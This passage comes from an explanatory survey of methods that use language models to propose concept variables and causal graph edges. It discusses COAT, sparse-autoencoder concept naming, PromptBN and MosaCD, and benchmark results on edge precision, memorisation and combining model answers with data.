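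An algorithm then uses statistical tests to keep the variables that carry information about the rating beyond what the others provide. The goal is to find the rating's Markov blanket, which consists of the rating's causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects.

Next, COAT sorts the reviews into clusters with similar variable values and finds the cluster whose ratings are hardest to predict, as measured by entropy. Suppose 90% of the reviews praising an apple's sweetness give a high rating, but only 50% of the reviews that don't mention sweetness do. The entropy is then 0.47 bits in the first cluster and 1 bit in the second. COAT therefore prompts the language model with reviews from the second cluster and asks for new variables. It repeats these steps until the Markov blanket stops changing or it reaches a set number of rounds.

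If the language model proposes an irrelevant variable, such as the length of the customer's name, the tests should discard it. If the model misses a relevant variable in the first round, it can propose it in the next. But COAT can't find a variable that the model never proposes, and its tests are only as reliable as the second model's reading of the reviews.

An extended version of COAT also looks for variables that would help orient an edge. In the chest clinic, data can't determine the direction of the edge between smoking and bronchitis. But suppose the patients' notes also mentioned air pollution, which causes bronchitis and is unrelated to smoking. The two causes would form a v-structure at bronchitis, and the tests could rule out an edge from bronchitis to smoking.

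### Taking the variables from a trained network

A language model may propose variables that an image network cannot detect. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that the lists language models generated for photographs of skin lesions often included variables such as "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show. They instead started with a network already trained on the task and looked for variables that it had learned.

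They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's activity as a combination of many features. Its training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × total feature activity

so it has to reproduce the original activity while keeping most features at zero for any one image. The features have no names. To name one, the researchers show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't, and ask what it responds to. They tell GPT-4.1 not to answer with the name of a class.

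A name found this way is only a guess, so the researchers train a new layer to serve as the bottleneck instead of using the features themselves. For each variable, GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images by whether the named thing is present, and the new layer learns to predict those labels. Naming and annotation together cost about 16 cents per variable, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird variables and $424 for ImageNet's 2,648.

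On the birds, the resulting model was 73.7% accurate, compared with 58.1% for the label-free method under the same limit on explanation length and 76.7% for the original network. Under this limit, it takes five variables on average to account for 95% of the total contribution to a class's score, so others can still have a small effect. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* simplifies this to five variables per prediction.

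GPT-4.1 also made naming mistakes. It gave some variables for moles names that referred to skin tone, probably because the researchers had highlighted part of each image and GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting. Accuracy doesn't reliably reveal such mistakes. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the names with random words and had the images annotated accordingly, the model was less accurate if its explanations used three to five variables, but about as accurate as before if they used ten or more.

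*Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a related method that applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP. A language model then scores the named variables, giving low scores to any that describe the image background. This can keep misleading shortcuts out of the bottleneck if the language model identifies them.

### Asking for the edges

Apart from COAT, these methods produce flat bottlenecks. A graph bottleneck also needs edges, and the simplest way to get them from a language model is to ask about each ordered pair of variables, for example whether smoking causes bronchitis. This takes n(n − 1) questions for n variables, or 56 for the eight variables of the Asia network.

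Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Order* that this approach gives a wrong graph even if every answer is correct. Smoking does cause breathlessness, so the correct answer for that pair is yes. But in the Asia network smoking acts only through the diseases, so a direct edge from smoking to breathlessness is an error. The approach adds a false edge for every pair in which one variable affects the other only indirectly. Asia has ten such pairs, so the graph gets ten false edges on top of the eight true ones.

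Vashishtha and colleagues propose asking a language model for a causal order instead of edges. In a causal order, every cause comes before its effects. For example, smoking comes first, then bronchitis and lung cancer, then breathlessness, and this is correct whether or not smoking also has a direct edge to breathlessness. The order determines which way an edge can run, and the data are then used to find which edges exist. They ask about three variables at a time and tell the model to avoid cycles. With n variables, each pair appears in n − 2 triples, so they take a majority vote on its direction and ask a stronger model to break ties.

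Wrong answers about separate pairs of variables can combine into cycles, and a graph with a cycle has no causal order. On Child, a medical network with 20 variables, GPT-3.5's answers about pairs produced more than 3,000 cycles. Its answers about triples produced none, and the resulting order contradicted only one true edge. The method can also leave variables out of the order, as it did with 13 of the 22 variables in a network about neuropathic pain.

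Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, ask for the whole graph at once, in a method called PromptBN. Shortened to a few of the Asia variables, their prompt amounts to this:

> Infer a Bayesian network from these yes-or-no variables: smoke (smoking), lung (lung cancer), bronc (bronchitis), either (tuberculosis versus lung cancer/bronchitis), dysp (dyspnoea). Give the parents of each variable, then list every edge with a reason. The graph must not contain a cycle.

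Dyspnoea is the medical term for breathlessness. The published extract from the answer gives it two parents, with a reason for each edge:

| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| bronc | dysp | "Bronchitis can cause dyspnoea." |
| either | dysp | "Either tuberculosis or lung cancer can cause dyspnoea." |

The second reason doesn't match the prompt, which wrongly includes bronchitis in its description of "either". The answer uses the correct definition from the published network, which the language model may have reproduced from its training data.

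A program checks that the list of parents agrees with the list of edges and that the graph has no cycles. If either check fails, it prompts the language model again. These checks catch careless mistakes but can't detect false causal claims, such as an edge from bronchitis to smoking.

The number of queries differs greatly between the methods. Alarm, the patient-monitoring network, has 37 variables:

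| What the language model has to answer | Queries for n variables | Asia | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether A causes B, for every ordered pair | n(n − 1) | 56 | 1,332 |
| How three variables are related, for every triple | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 56 | 7,770 |
| What a variable causes, for each variable in turn | about n | 8 | 37 |
| The whole graph | 1, plus retries | 1 | 1 |

Besides costing less, the single prompt lets the language model consider the other variables when it proposes an edge. If the list includes "lung cancer", for example, the model can recognise that smoking may affect breathlessness through lung cancer, and so leave out the direct edge from smoking to breathlessness.

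### Combining the answers with data

A language model can answer all these questions without seeing any data. When data are available, researchers can combine its answers with a discovery algorithm, and how they combine them determines what happens to a wrong answer.

One option is to treat the language model's answers as facts. Vashishtha and colleagues run PC, an algorithm that builds a graph from independence tests, and use the language model's causal order to orient the edges that PC leaves undirected. The language model then decides only the directions that PC can't determine from the data, but this also means that the data can't be used to detect the model's mistakes. In C2BM, De Felice and colleagues also let the language model delete undirected edges.

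Another option is to turn the answer into a prior probability, which data can raise or lower. Vashishtha and colleagues do this by supplying the causal order to CaMML, an algorithm that searches for the best-scoring graph. Suppose an answer gives an edge a prior probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and the data are 20 times as likely without the edge as with it. The odds fall to 9 to 20 and the probability to 0.31. Enough data can therefore remove an invented edge. But if the data are equally likely with the edge in either direction, the odds on its direction don't change, and the language model's answer still determines the direction.

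Zhang and colleagues use data to limit the language model's choices. Their second method, ReActBN, starts from the PromptBN graph. A program tries every possible addition, removal or reversal of a single edge and scores each resulting graph by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = log-likelihood − ½ × number of parameters × log(number of cases)

The first term rewards fit and the second penalises complexity. With 100 cases, an extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than 2.3 to improve the score. In each of up to 20 rounds, the language model picks one of the ten best-scoring changes or stops, so it can't make a bad change that ranks outside the top ten in that round. However, BIC gives Markov equivalent graphs the same score, so the score can't correct the language model's choice between them.

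### When the language model and the data disagree

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Li and Russo, 2026) uses a framework called Causal Assumption-based Argumentation, which treats possible edges and independences as assumptions. Its rules specify which assumptions conflict, for example because together they would create a cycle. A program then searches for a set of assumptions that don't conflict.

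In their example, education and race both influence occupation, while education and occupation influence income. One statistical test correctly indicates that education and race are independent. Another wrongly indicates that they are also independent among people with the same occupation. Since both influence occupation, they should be dependent in that group, just as the two diseases were among breathless smokers. The two results can't both be true if the other test results are, so the program discards the least credible results until some graph fits the rest. An ordinary algorithm that accepted every test result left part of this graph undirected.

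The language model supplies the directions. One prompt lists all the variables, asks which directions must hold and which are impossible, and tells the model to leave out anything doubtful. Li and Russo run it five times and keep only the unanimous answers. This works well against random errors, because a mistake with a one-in-five chance of appearing in each run will appear in all five in only about one of 3,000 sets of five runs. It doesn't help against a mistake that the model makes every time. As a further precaution, the model can orient a link that the tests have left in place but can't add one.

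Despite the name, the current version does not really weigh the language model's answers against the tests. The tests can block an answer only by removing the link. If the link remains, the program treats the language model's direction as fact and discards test results until the rest fit it. A wrong direction can therefore make the program discard correct test results. When the tests were accurate and the language model's answers were poor, adding the answers lowered the graph's F1 score by 0.12 on average. Conversely, in one group of 15-variable graphs, mistaken tests blocked 14% of the correct directions that the language model could have contributed.

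Li and Russo also gave the same answers, as hard constraints, to an ordinary algorithm. Argumentation did slightly better than this on graphs with five variables (an F1 score of 0.81 against 0.80) and slightly worse on graphs with 15 (0.65 against 0.67), so it added little once the language model's answers were included. Those answers may have been unusually good, because the prompt contained descriptions of the variables written by another language model that had been shown the true graph.

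*Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds one graph from a language model and another from data, then compares them. The language model first writes a schema that sorts the variables into likely root causes, intermediate steps and outcomes. The schema also lists forbidden directions, such as from a blood test to a patient's age. The model then judges every ordered pair of variables several times. A verification step keeps an edge only if there is a plausible mechanism for that particular pair. Without this step, a rule that age may affect test results would produce an edge from age to every test.

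Edges that appear in both graphs go straight into the final one. For each disputed edge, a program calculates

S = λ × BIC gain + β × HSIC gain + γ × language-model prior

The HSIC gain measures how much dependence the edge explains beyond what the current parents already explain, including curved relationships. The prior gets less weight when the meaning of the language model's explanations changes between runs. The program accepts the edge if S is positive and adding the edge creates no cycle. If the edge points in opposite directions in the two graphs, the program keeps the direction with the higher score.

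This way, the program can use the data to reject a wrong answer from the language model. A mistake in the schema is harder to catch, because the judgements and their verification are both based on the same schema. The program also never scores an edge that appears in both graphs, so if the algorithm and the language model make the same mistake, it goes into the final graph unchecked.

### Agents that leave the edges to algorithms

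Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, reject all of these combinations and would not let a language model supply any edges, directions, priors or constraints. They argue that once a language model's answers enter the search, nobody can easily tell whether an edge reflects the data, a common belief in the training text or the wording of a prompt. Argumentation partly meets this objection because it records which assumptions the program accepted and discarded.

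They would still use agents, meaning language models that can operate software tools. On their platform, causal-learn+, agents summarise the data, flag missing values, explain what each discovery algorithm assumes and recommend one. The user chooses an algorithm, and an agent can then run it and explain the result. The algorithm alone determines the edges. An agent may point out that published research rules out an edge, but this becomes a constraint only if the user or a specialist approves it. The platform records suggestions, decisions and settings separately so people can trace them.

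An agent can still damage the graph under this arrangement by recommending an algorithm that wrongly assumes there are no unmeasured common causes, or by suggesting that the user drop a variable that matters. Either mistake could change many edges at once. The user has to approve the step and other people can find it in the record, but this safeguard is weakest for users without training in causal methods, who are among those the platform is meant to help. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their approach with answers from nearly 20,000 people to a 50-question personality test, but they don't measure how often users notice bad advice.

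Their rule also leaves some graphs with undirected edges. An algorithm based on independence tests won't orient the edge between smoking and bronchitis, and C2BM can't compute a prediction until somebody does. Under the rule, the user or a specialist must choose the direction. A user who is less accurate on the subject than the language model may approve whatever direction it suggests.

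## How often the proposed edges are right

Researchers first tested language models on single pairs of variables. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported that the models could identify the cause in a cause-effect pair with high accuracy. Zečević, Willig and colleagues objected in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that a model can do this by repeating causal statements from its training text, without inferring anything about causes.

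A repeated statement is good enough for a graph bottleneck if it is correct. But accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to the accuracy of a whole graph. In a typical pair test, the researchers already know that one variable causes the other, so guessing gives the right direction half the time. A model that builds a graph must also recognise the pairs with no edge, which usually far outnumber the pairs with one.

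Take a graph with 20 variables and 25 edges. It has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, and 355 of them have no edge. Suppose a model recognises 60% of the true edges and wrongly answers yes for 30% of the other pairs:

true edges proposed: 0.60 × 25 = 15

false edges proposed: 0.30 × 355 ≈ 107

Only 15 of the 122 proposed edges, about 12%, are real. For half of its proposals to be correct, the model would have to cut its false-positive rate from 30% to about 4% while still finding the same 15 real edges. Its overall accuracy of 69% is misleading, because answering no to every question would give 93%.

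For this reason, researchers usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of proposed edges that appear in the reference graph, the published graph used for scoring. Recall is the share of the reference graph's edges that the model proposes. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, precision is 0.12, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.20.

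### Twelve models on six published graphs

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues put about 2.5 million such questions to 12 open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The six graphs come from CausalGraphBench, a collection of 35 published graphs assembled by Babakov and colleagues. That group had already found in 2025 that asking about each pair separately can produce poor graphs. For every ordered pair, the model answered yes or no and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The simplest of the five prompts gave only the variables' names, and others added definitions, worked examples or a request for step-by-step reasoning.

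Recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. The models typically found about half of the true edges or more, but also proposed many more false edges than true ones. The table shows averages for the five models with at least 31 billion parameters.

| Graph | Variables | Edges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (chest clinic) | 7 | 8 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
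| River Status (ecology) | 15 | 25 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| COVID (vaccine risks and benefits) | 20 | 26 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Coal Gasifier (industrial risk) | 39 | 39 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 70 | 123 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Munin1 (nerve and muscle tests) | 186 | 273 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The COVID graph is almost the same size as the one in the example. Precision on it was 0.41, compared with 0.12 in the example, because the models wrongly answered yes for far fewer than 30% of the pairs. On the three largest graphs, precision was lower than in the example.

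Another way to score a graph is to count the changes needed to turn it into the reference graph. On Hepar2, the larger models' graphs needed more than 900 changes on average, while a graph with no edges would need only 123. By this measure, an empty graph would have beaten the larger models' average on every reference graph except AsiaM. An empty graph is useless, but the comparison shows how much work a person would have to do to correct the models' proposals.

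Larger models scored higher on some graphs. Compared with the models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, they raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.68 on AsiaM and from 0.28 to 0.40 on COVID, but F1 stayed at 0.03 on Munin1. All these models are much smaller than today's leading ones, so the scores don't show what the best current models could do.

The 0.68 on AsiaM may be inflated, because AsiaM is a version of the chest-clinic network, a standard example since 1988. Kumar and colleagues tested for familiarity with the graphs by giving each model only a graph's source and subject and asking it to list the variables. Five models, including four of the five larger ones, listed AsiaM's variables accurately enough to count as possibly familiar with it. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, then reproduced the edges with a single error. No model counted as possibly familiar with any of the other five graphs.

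### What kinds of mistakes the models made

False edges were more common between variables that are causally related in another way. When A influenced B only through other variables, the models wrongly labeled the relation direct 40% of the time. When the true edge ran from B to A, they accepted the reversed edge 36% of the time. For all other pairs without an edge, the false-edge rate was 28%. The models' stated confidence was also high, at least 80% for 81% of the false edges on indirect relations and for 85% of the reversed edges.

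Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models often detect that two variables are related but get the relationship wrong. This explains only a small share of the false edges, since 89% of them join pairs that, like most pairs, have neither a reversed edge nor an indirect path from A to B. The overall rates also mainly reflect one graph, Munin1, which accounted for 83% of the questions.

The wording of the prompts may have caused some of the mistakes about indirect causes. Three of the five prompts asked whether A causes B and mentioned direct causation only in the request for a confidence score. The two that asked for reasoning never asked whether the cause was direct, so answering yes for an indirect cause could be correct.

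In a follow-up with clearer wording, four models had to choose between an edge from A to B, an edge from B to A and no direct edge. On Munin1, they still drew an edge for 13% to 91% of the pairs that have none, depending on the model.

The same model can also propose few edges or many, depending on the prompt. When Llama-3.3-70B received the variables' definitions, it found 16% of the true edges on average, with a precision of 0.30. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it found 84%, with a precision of 0.17. The answer was yes in three of the five worked examples, but fewer than 1% of the pairs in Munin1 are edges. The examples may therefore have led the model to answer yes too often.

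The larger models' stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only about 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance, so a program can't rely on it to choose which edges to keep. The wording of the prompts may partly explain this result too. The question in most of them was how confident the model was that A directly causes B, so a model that answered no could reasonably give a low number, which the scoring then treated as low confidence in its answer. This ambiguity doesn't affect the false edges, because the model answered yes for those.

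Agreement between the five prompts was a better guide to correctness than stated confidence. It was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 77% of the time. Keeping only the edges that at least four prompts supported removed 45% of the larger models' edges and raised precision from 0.25 to 0.33, while F1 barely changed. The advantage over stated confidence was not statistically significant, but with only six graphs the test could not have reached significance whatever the results.

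All these scores treat the published graph as correct. But each graph's makers chose which influences to include and how finely to divide them, so some of the "false" edges may be defensible.

### Newer models and less familiar graphs

A newer model did far better on a small graph. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, report that GPT-5.2 scored close to 1.00 on the eight-variable Asia network. Their scoring separates wrong answers from uncertain ones. They asked about each pair twice, once for the probability of an edge and once for the probability of no edge. If the two answers conflicted or were too close, they recorded the pair as uncertain. They then calculated

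adjusted precision = TP / (TP + FP + α × UN)

adjusted recall = TP / (TP + FN + β × UE)

TP is the number of true edges found, FP the number of false edges proposed and FN the number of true edges rejected. UN is the number of uncertain answers on pairs without an edge, and UE the number on pairs with one. The weights α and β, between 0 and 1, set the penalty for uncertain answers.

Suppose a model finds six of Asia's eight edges, proposes two false ones, and is uncertain about the other two true edges and four pairs without an edge. With both weights at 0, the uncertain answers don't count as errors, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 1. With both at 0.5, each counts as half an error, so precision falls to 0.60 and recall to 0.86. Raising the weights from 0 to 1 cut the F1 score by about 0.29 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for gpt-oss-20b, but GPT-5.2's score stayed near 1.00.

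Patel and colleagues also varied how much information the models were given about each variable. With names alone, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 and the larger GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. With the richest descriptions, which included explicit causal hints that revealed part of the graph, they scored 0.84 and 0.82. Several weaker models drew a direct edge from smoking to breathlessness even when told that the effect was indirect.

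GPT-5.2's result shows that a strong model can get all or nearly all the edges of a small, famous graph right, but not whether it worked them out or remembered them. Patel and colleagues discuss graph size as a factor in reliability, but they tested only the Asia graph.

*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares models on two less familiar graphs, both made by experts and about children's walking. One covers the energy used in walking and has 11 variables and 30 edges. The other covers changes in gait after surgery and has 8 variables and 16 edges. Given descriptions of the variables, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached an F1 of 0.55 on the first graph and 0.71 on the second.

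These scores are much higher than the 0.14 on Hepar2, but the graphs are also much denser. More than a quarter of the ordered pairs are edges, compared with about one in 40 on Hepar2. A program that proposed every possible edge would score 0.43 on the energy graph and 0.44 on the gait graph, so the model's 0.55 is a modest improvement. On the energy graph, Qwen3-14B working from names alone proposed too few edges rather than too many, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.47.

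Batool and colleagues then gave DeepSeek passages from a collection of more than 2,500 papers on cerebral palsy, which excluded the two papers that contained the graphs. The best retrieval method raised F1 on the energy graph from 0.55 to 0.83. On the gait graph, every retrieval method lowered F1, from 0.71 for the model on its own to between 0.48 and 0.63. A paper may describe a correlation or an indirect effect, and a model can mistake either for a direct edge.

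Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, tested larger graphs with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. Their method, MosaCD, uses independence tests on data to find which variables are linked. It then asks the language model repeatedly for the direction of each link, giving the possible answers in both orders because the model tends to favour the one listed first. MosaCD keeps a direction only if the majority answer is the same under both orders and doesn't conflict with the test results or create a cycle. It then uses the directions it has kept to help determine others.

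On a graph of river flow with 211 variables, MosaCD reached an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the best data-only method. On a gene network with 283 variables, the scores were 0.18 and 0.06. GPT-4o-mini, when asked for the whole graph directly, scored 0.22 on river flow and 0.08 on genes. The language model's knowledge therefore helped on both, but most of the edges in the gene network were still missing or wrong.

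### Where the correct edges come from

A model might propose a correct edge because it memorized the published graph, because its training text often stated the relation, or because it can infer the relation from what it has learned about the variables. The score is the same in each case, but a memorized graph can't help with variables that nobody has put in a graph before, whereas knowledge about those variables might.

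Some correct edges can't come from remembering the benchmark. Lyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on three graphs released after its training data ended. When asked for the whole graph, the model scored 0.55 on each of two graphs with 11 variables, one about COVID and one about Alzheimer's disease. Its training data may still have described the individual relations in these graphs. The model scored only 0.12 on Hepar2, which had been public for years and may well have been in its training data.

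Lyu and colleagues also replaced the variables' names with those of animals, colours or atoms, which don't keep the meaning as synonyms do. The table shows F1 scores with the real names and then with the unrelated ones.

| Method | Asia | Insurance | Hepar2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model asked for the whole graph | 0.71 → 0.22 | 0.27 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| Causal Disco (language model and data) | 0.86 → 0.46 | 0.65 → 0.22 | 0.92 → 0.25 |
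| MosaCD (language model and data) | 0.93 → 0.67 | 0.87 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.36 |
| PC (data only) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

On Hepar2, Causal Disco fell from 0.92 to 0.25, about the same as PC, so its whole advantage on that graph depended on the original names. This doesn't prove that the model had memorised the graph, and Lyu and colleagues don't claim that it had. The new names also prevent the model from using legitimate medical knowledge, which even a liver specialist couldn't apply to variables called "otter" and "violet".

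The test is more useful for showing what happens when a language model has no basis for an answer. Ideally, the model would decline to answer and the method would rely on the data. MosaCD came close to this because it discards inconsistent answers, and it matched or beat PC's score on all three graphs. Causal Disco scored well below PC on Asia and Insurance, so the language model's guesses made its graphs worse.

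Renaming variables doesn't necessarily hide which graph they come from. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, gave the variables of 26 published networks new names that kept their meaning, such as "endemic_travel" for "asia". They later asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate from 0 to 10 how easily someone could identify each network. Alarm, the patient-monitoring network, scored 9, partly because Claude recognised its combination of 37 variables and its groups of variables about heart rate and ventilation. For some well-known networks, Claude matched the new names to the original ones. Renaming worked better on obscure networks. Mildew, a model of crop disease, went from 7 to 2 when the prompt contained only names.

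A model can recognise a network without remembering its edges. Kitson and Constantinou used smaller models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to propose the edges, and did not test whether those models recognised the networks. The published scores show no sign that familiarity helped. The language models' average F1 was 0.54 on the six networks that Claude rated 8 or higher and 0.60 on the twelve it rated 3 or lower, though those twelve were also somewhat smaller.

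In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested how variable names affect a different task, answering causal questions. Each question in their main test supplies the probabilities needed to answer it, so a model could in principle answer correctly whatever the names. They replaced the names with placeholders such as X1 and X2. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of nine large open-weight models fell from 64.2% to 57.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The drop was large for familiar topics. For smoking, it was 12 points in tests on five smaller models. There was no drop for questions that originally used made-up words.

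This suggests that the models often relied on familiarity with the topic instead of the numbers. But the replacement sometimes damaged the question. One question gives the probability that an alarm rings for people who drink coffee and for people who don't, then asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely. The program replaced "drinking" in the last sentence with a placeholder but left "drink coffee" unchanged in the others, so the altered question no longer clearly refers to the condition described. In two further tests without a supplied causal model, the program replaced every noun. This removed information that the questions depend on, so the drops of 30 and 18 points in those tests are hard to interpret.

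Most of the models also had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, lost only 3 points in the main test. An earlier benchmark, Corr2Cause, gave results similar to those of *Caliper*. Patel and colleagues report that models scored barely above chance on it and that their performance collapsed when the variables were renamed.

How often a relation appears in the training text may also affect accuracy. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2025), cited by Kumar and colleagues, links the models' causal predictions to this frequency. If this holds generally, the models will be most reliable about relations already found in textbooks and least reliable about new or rarely studied ones, where a proposed graph would be most useful.

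### Whether the models know how strong an effect is

A correct edge is not enough for a prediction, because the model also needs to know how strongly the parent affects the child. C2BM learns this from data, while BIRD takes its starting values from a language model's ratings. Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, tested whether language models can supply the strengths directly. They gave four models the correct graph and asked for an equation for each variable:

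child = β₀ + β₁ × parent₁ + β₂ × parent₂ + …

Each coefficient is the amount the child changes when one parent rises by one unit and the others stay the same, such as the extra spending for each additional dollar of income. The researchers compared the answers with coefficients fitted to real data for seven graphs of at most 15 variables.

No model was best on every graph. On a measure of distance from the fitted coefficients, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 were each closest on three graphs, and Llama 3.3 70B was closest on one. The researchers repeated every test 25 times with the models' randomness setting at its minimum, but the three larger models still gave different coefficients from run to run. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was more consistent but usually less accurate. Two people who built a bottleneck from the same graph and prompt could therefore get different predictions.

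Yamaoka and colleagues also added a false edge to a graph about spending, in four different places. Each time, the coefficients moved further from the fitted ones for three of the models but closer for GPT-5.4. The test covers only one graph, but it suggests that mistakes about edges can also affect the coefficients, though not always for the worse.

### Whether language models should decide edges at all

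Wrong edges did little harm to C2BM's accuracy, but they can do more harm when a language model uses the graph to answer questions. *NoisyCausal* (Xu and Fu, 2026) tested this on invented scenarios with three to seven variables. Its method answered 81% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 65% without a graph and to 61% with a randomly rewired one.

In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should not influence which edges exist or which way they point, even as a prior that data can override. Zheng and colleagues took the same position in designing their causal discovery platform.

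Part of the argument by Wu and colleagues concerns how language models work. A language model computes the probability of a text one word at a time, using all the words before it:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

A causal graph instead computes the probability of each variable from its parents alone. Suppose rain makes the ground wet, and wet ground makes people walk carefully. In the graph, once we know that the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk. A language model with the word "rain" in its input may still use it to predict the next words. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes.

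This conclusion is too strong. The word-by-word formula holds for any text, including a correct explanation of why the ground is wet, so it doesn't prevent a model from storing accurate causal knowledge. Experiments are needed to show whether models do so, and the results depend heavily on the graph and the model.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument about priors. Many methods score a graph by adding a term based on the language model's answers to a term that measures how well the graph fits the data. Wu and colleagues object that the two terms may be on incompatible scales, so one can outweigh the other. Adding them is correct under Bayes' rule if the language model's term is the logarithm of a real prior probability, but a model's stated confidence often isn't one. Suppose a model gives an edge 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, but only 12% of such edges are real, as in the 20-variable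 example. The correct odds are about 1 to 7, so the model's odds are about 140 times too high. The data must offset that error before they can count against the edge.

Wu and colleagues also argue that prompts containing parts of the correct answer have inflated published results. The richest descriptions in Patel and colleagues' tests contained such hints, although the researchers disclosed them.

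The main reply is that language models and data make different mistakes, so combining them can correct both. Kitson and Constantinou provide the broadest evidence for this. They ran three discovery algorithms on simulated data and asked three language models for graphs. For each pair of variables, they then averaged the support for an edge in either direction, an undirected edge and no edge. Here is an invented case for smoking and bronchitis:

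| | Smoking → bronchitis | Bronchitis → smoking | Undirected | No edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Language models | 75% | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Average | 47.5% | 17.5% | 20% | 15% |

The algorithms assign fairly high confidence to an edge's existence but not to its direction, which the language models supply. The combined graph keeps an edge if its total support is at least 30% and gives it the better-supported direction, unless this would create a cycle.

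Across the 26 networks, the average F1 was 0.57 for the language models, 0.66 for the algorithms and 0.76 for the two combined. The combination scored higher than either alone on 22 networks. The algorithms found 80% of the true edges, compared with 60% for the language models. But when the language models found a true edge, they got its direction right 96% of the time, compared with 77% for the algorithms.

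Differences in how the studies posed the question may explain why that 96% seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that models accepted 36% of reversed edges. Kumar and colleagues mostly asked about each direction separately, so a model could answer yes to both, while Kitson and Constantinou asked for a whole graph with a direction for each edge. Models may often pick the better direction even if they are too ready to accept either one. The 96% may also be somewhat too high, because the model that wrote the new variable names had seen the correct graph, and some names hinted at causes, such as "vaccine_induced_coagulopathy".

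MosaCD's results also support using language models to choose the directions of links. Across 13 networks, about 5% of the directions it accepted from GPT-4o-mini were wrong, compared with 27% of those the standard algorithm inferred from v-structures. Filtering matters here, since MosaCD queries the model only about links that the data support and discards inconsistent answers. But it can't restore a link that the independence tests missed. With 100 cases from Hepar2, the tests missed so many links that even perfect directions would have given an F1 of only 0.15. With 10,000 cases, the limit was 0.72, and MosaCD reached 0.64.

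Combining the two sources can also damage a good result. For Sachs, the protein network, the algorithms' graph was one change away from the correct equivalence class, while the combined graph was 17 changes away, although it had a higher F1. A true prior would lose influence as data accumulated, but Kitson and Constantinou always gave the language models half the weight. They also simulated their data from the reference graphs, with no missing values or unmeasured causes. With messier data, the algorithms would do worse, and the language models might help more.

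Kumar and colleagues recommend treating the models' answers as soft priors and validating them externally. Data can often show whether an edge exists, but not always which direction it runs.

Wu and colleagues' proposal doesn't fully avoid this difficulty. They would use a language model to guide the search for a graph, for example by suggesting where to start, but choose the final graph by a score based on data. When both directions of an edge have the same BIC score, the search may keep the one the language model suggested. That direction would then come from the language model rather than the data, without anyone recording it as an assumption.

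## Whether the variable labels keep a stable meaning

A reader can learn something about smoking from an edge between "smoker" and "bronchitis" only if both labels mean what they appear to mean. A label can be so broad that changing the variable has no single effect. A language model may draw different edges when somebody replaces a label with a near-synonym. The value a model computes for a variable may also reflect something other than what the label names, as happened with "bone spur" in the badly weighted knee model.

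### Labels too broad to be causes

A blood test gives total cholesterol as one number, but most of that total is LDL and HDL. If LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which of the two rises. Spirtes and Scheines use this example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* to illustrate how one instruction can cover several different changes.

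Here is an invented formula for a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, in per cent:

risk = 2 + 0.08 × LDL − 0.10 × HDL

The intervention do(total cholesterol = 200) has no single result, because its effect on risk depends on whether LDL or HDL changes. For example, a patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 180 and a risk of 7.4%. Raising her total to 200 increases her risk to 9.0% if her LDL goes up, but lowers it to 5.4% if her HDL goes up.

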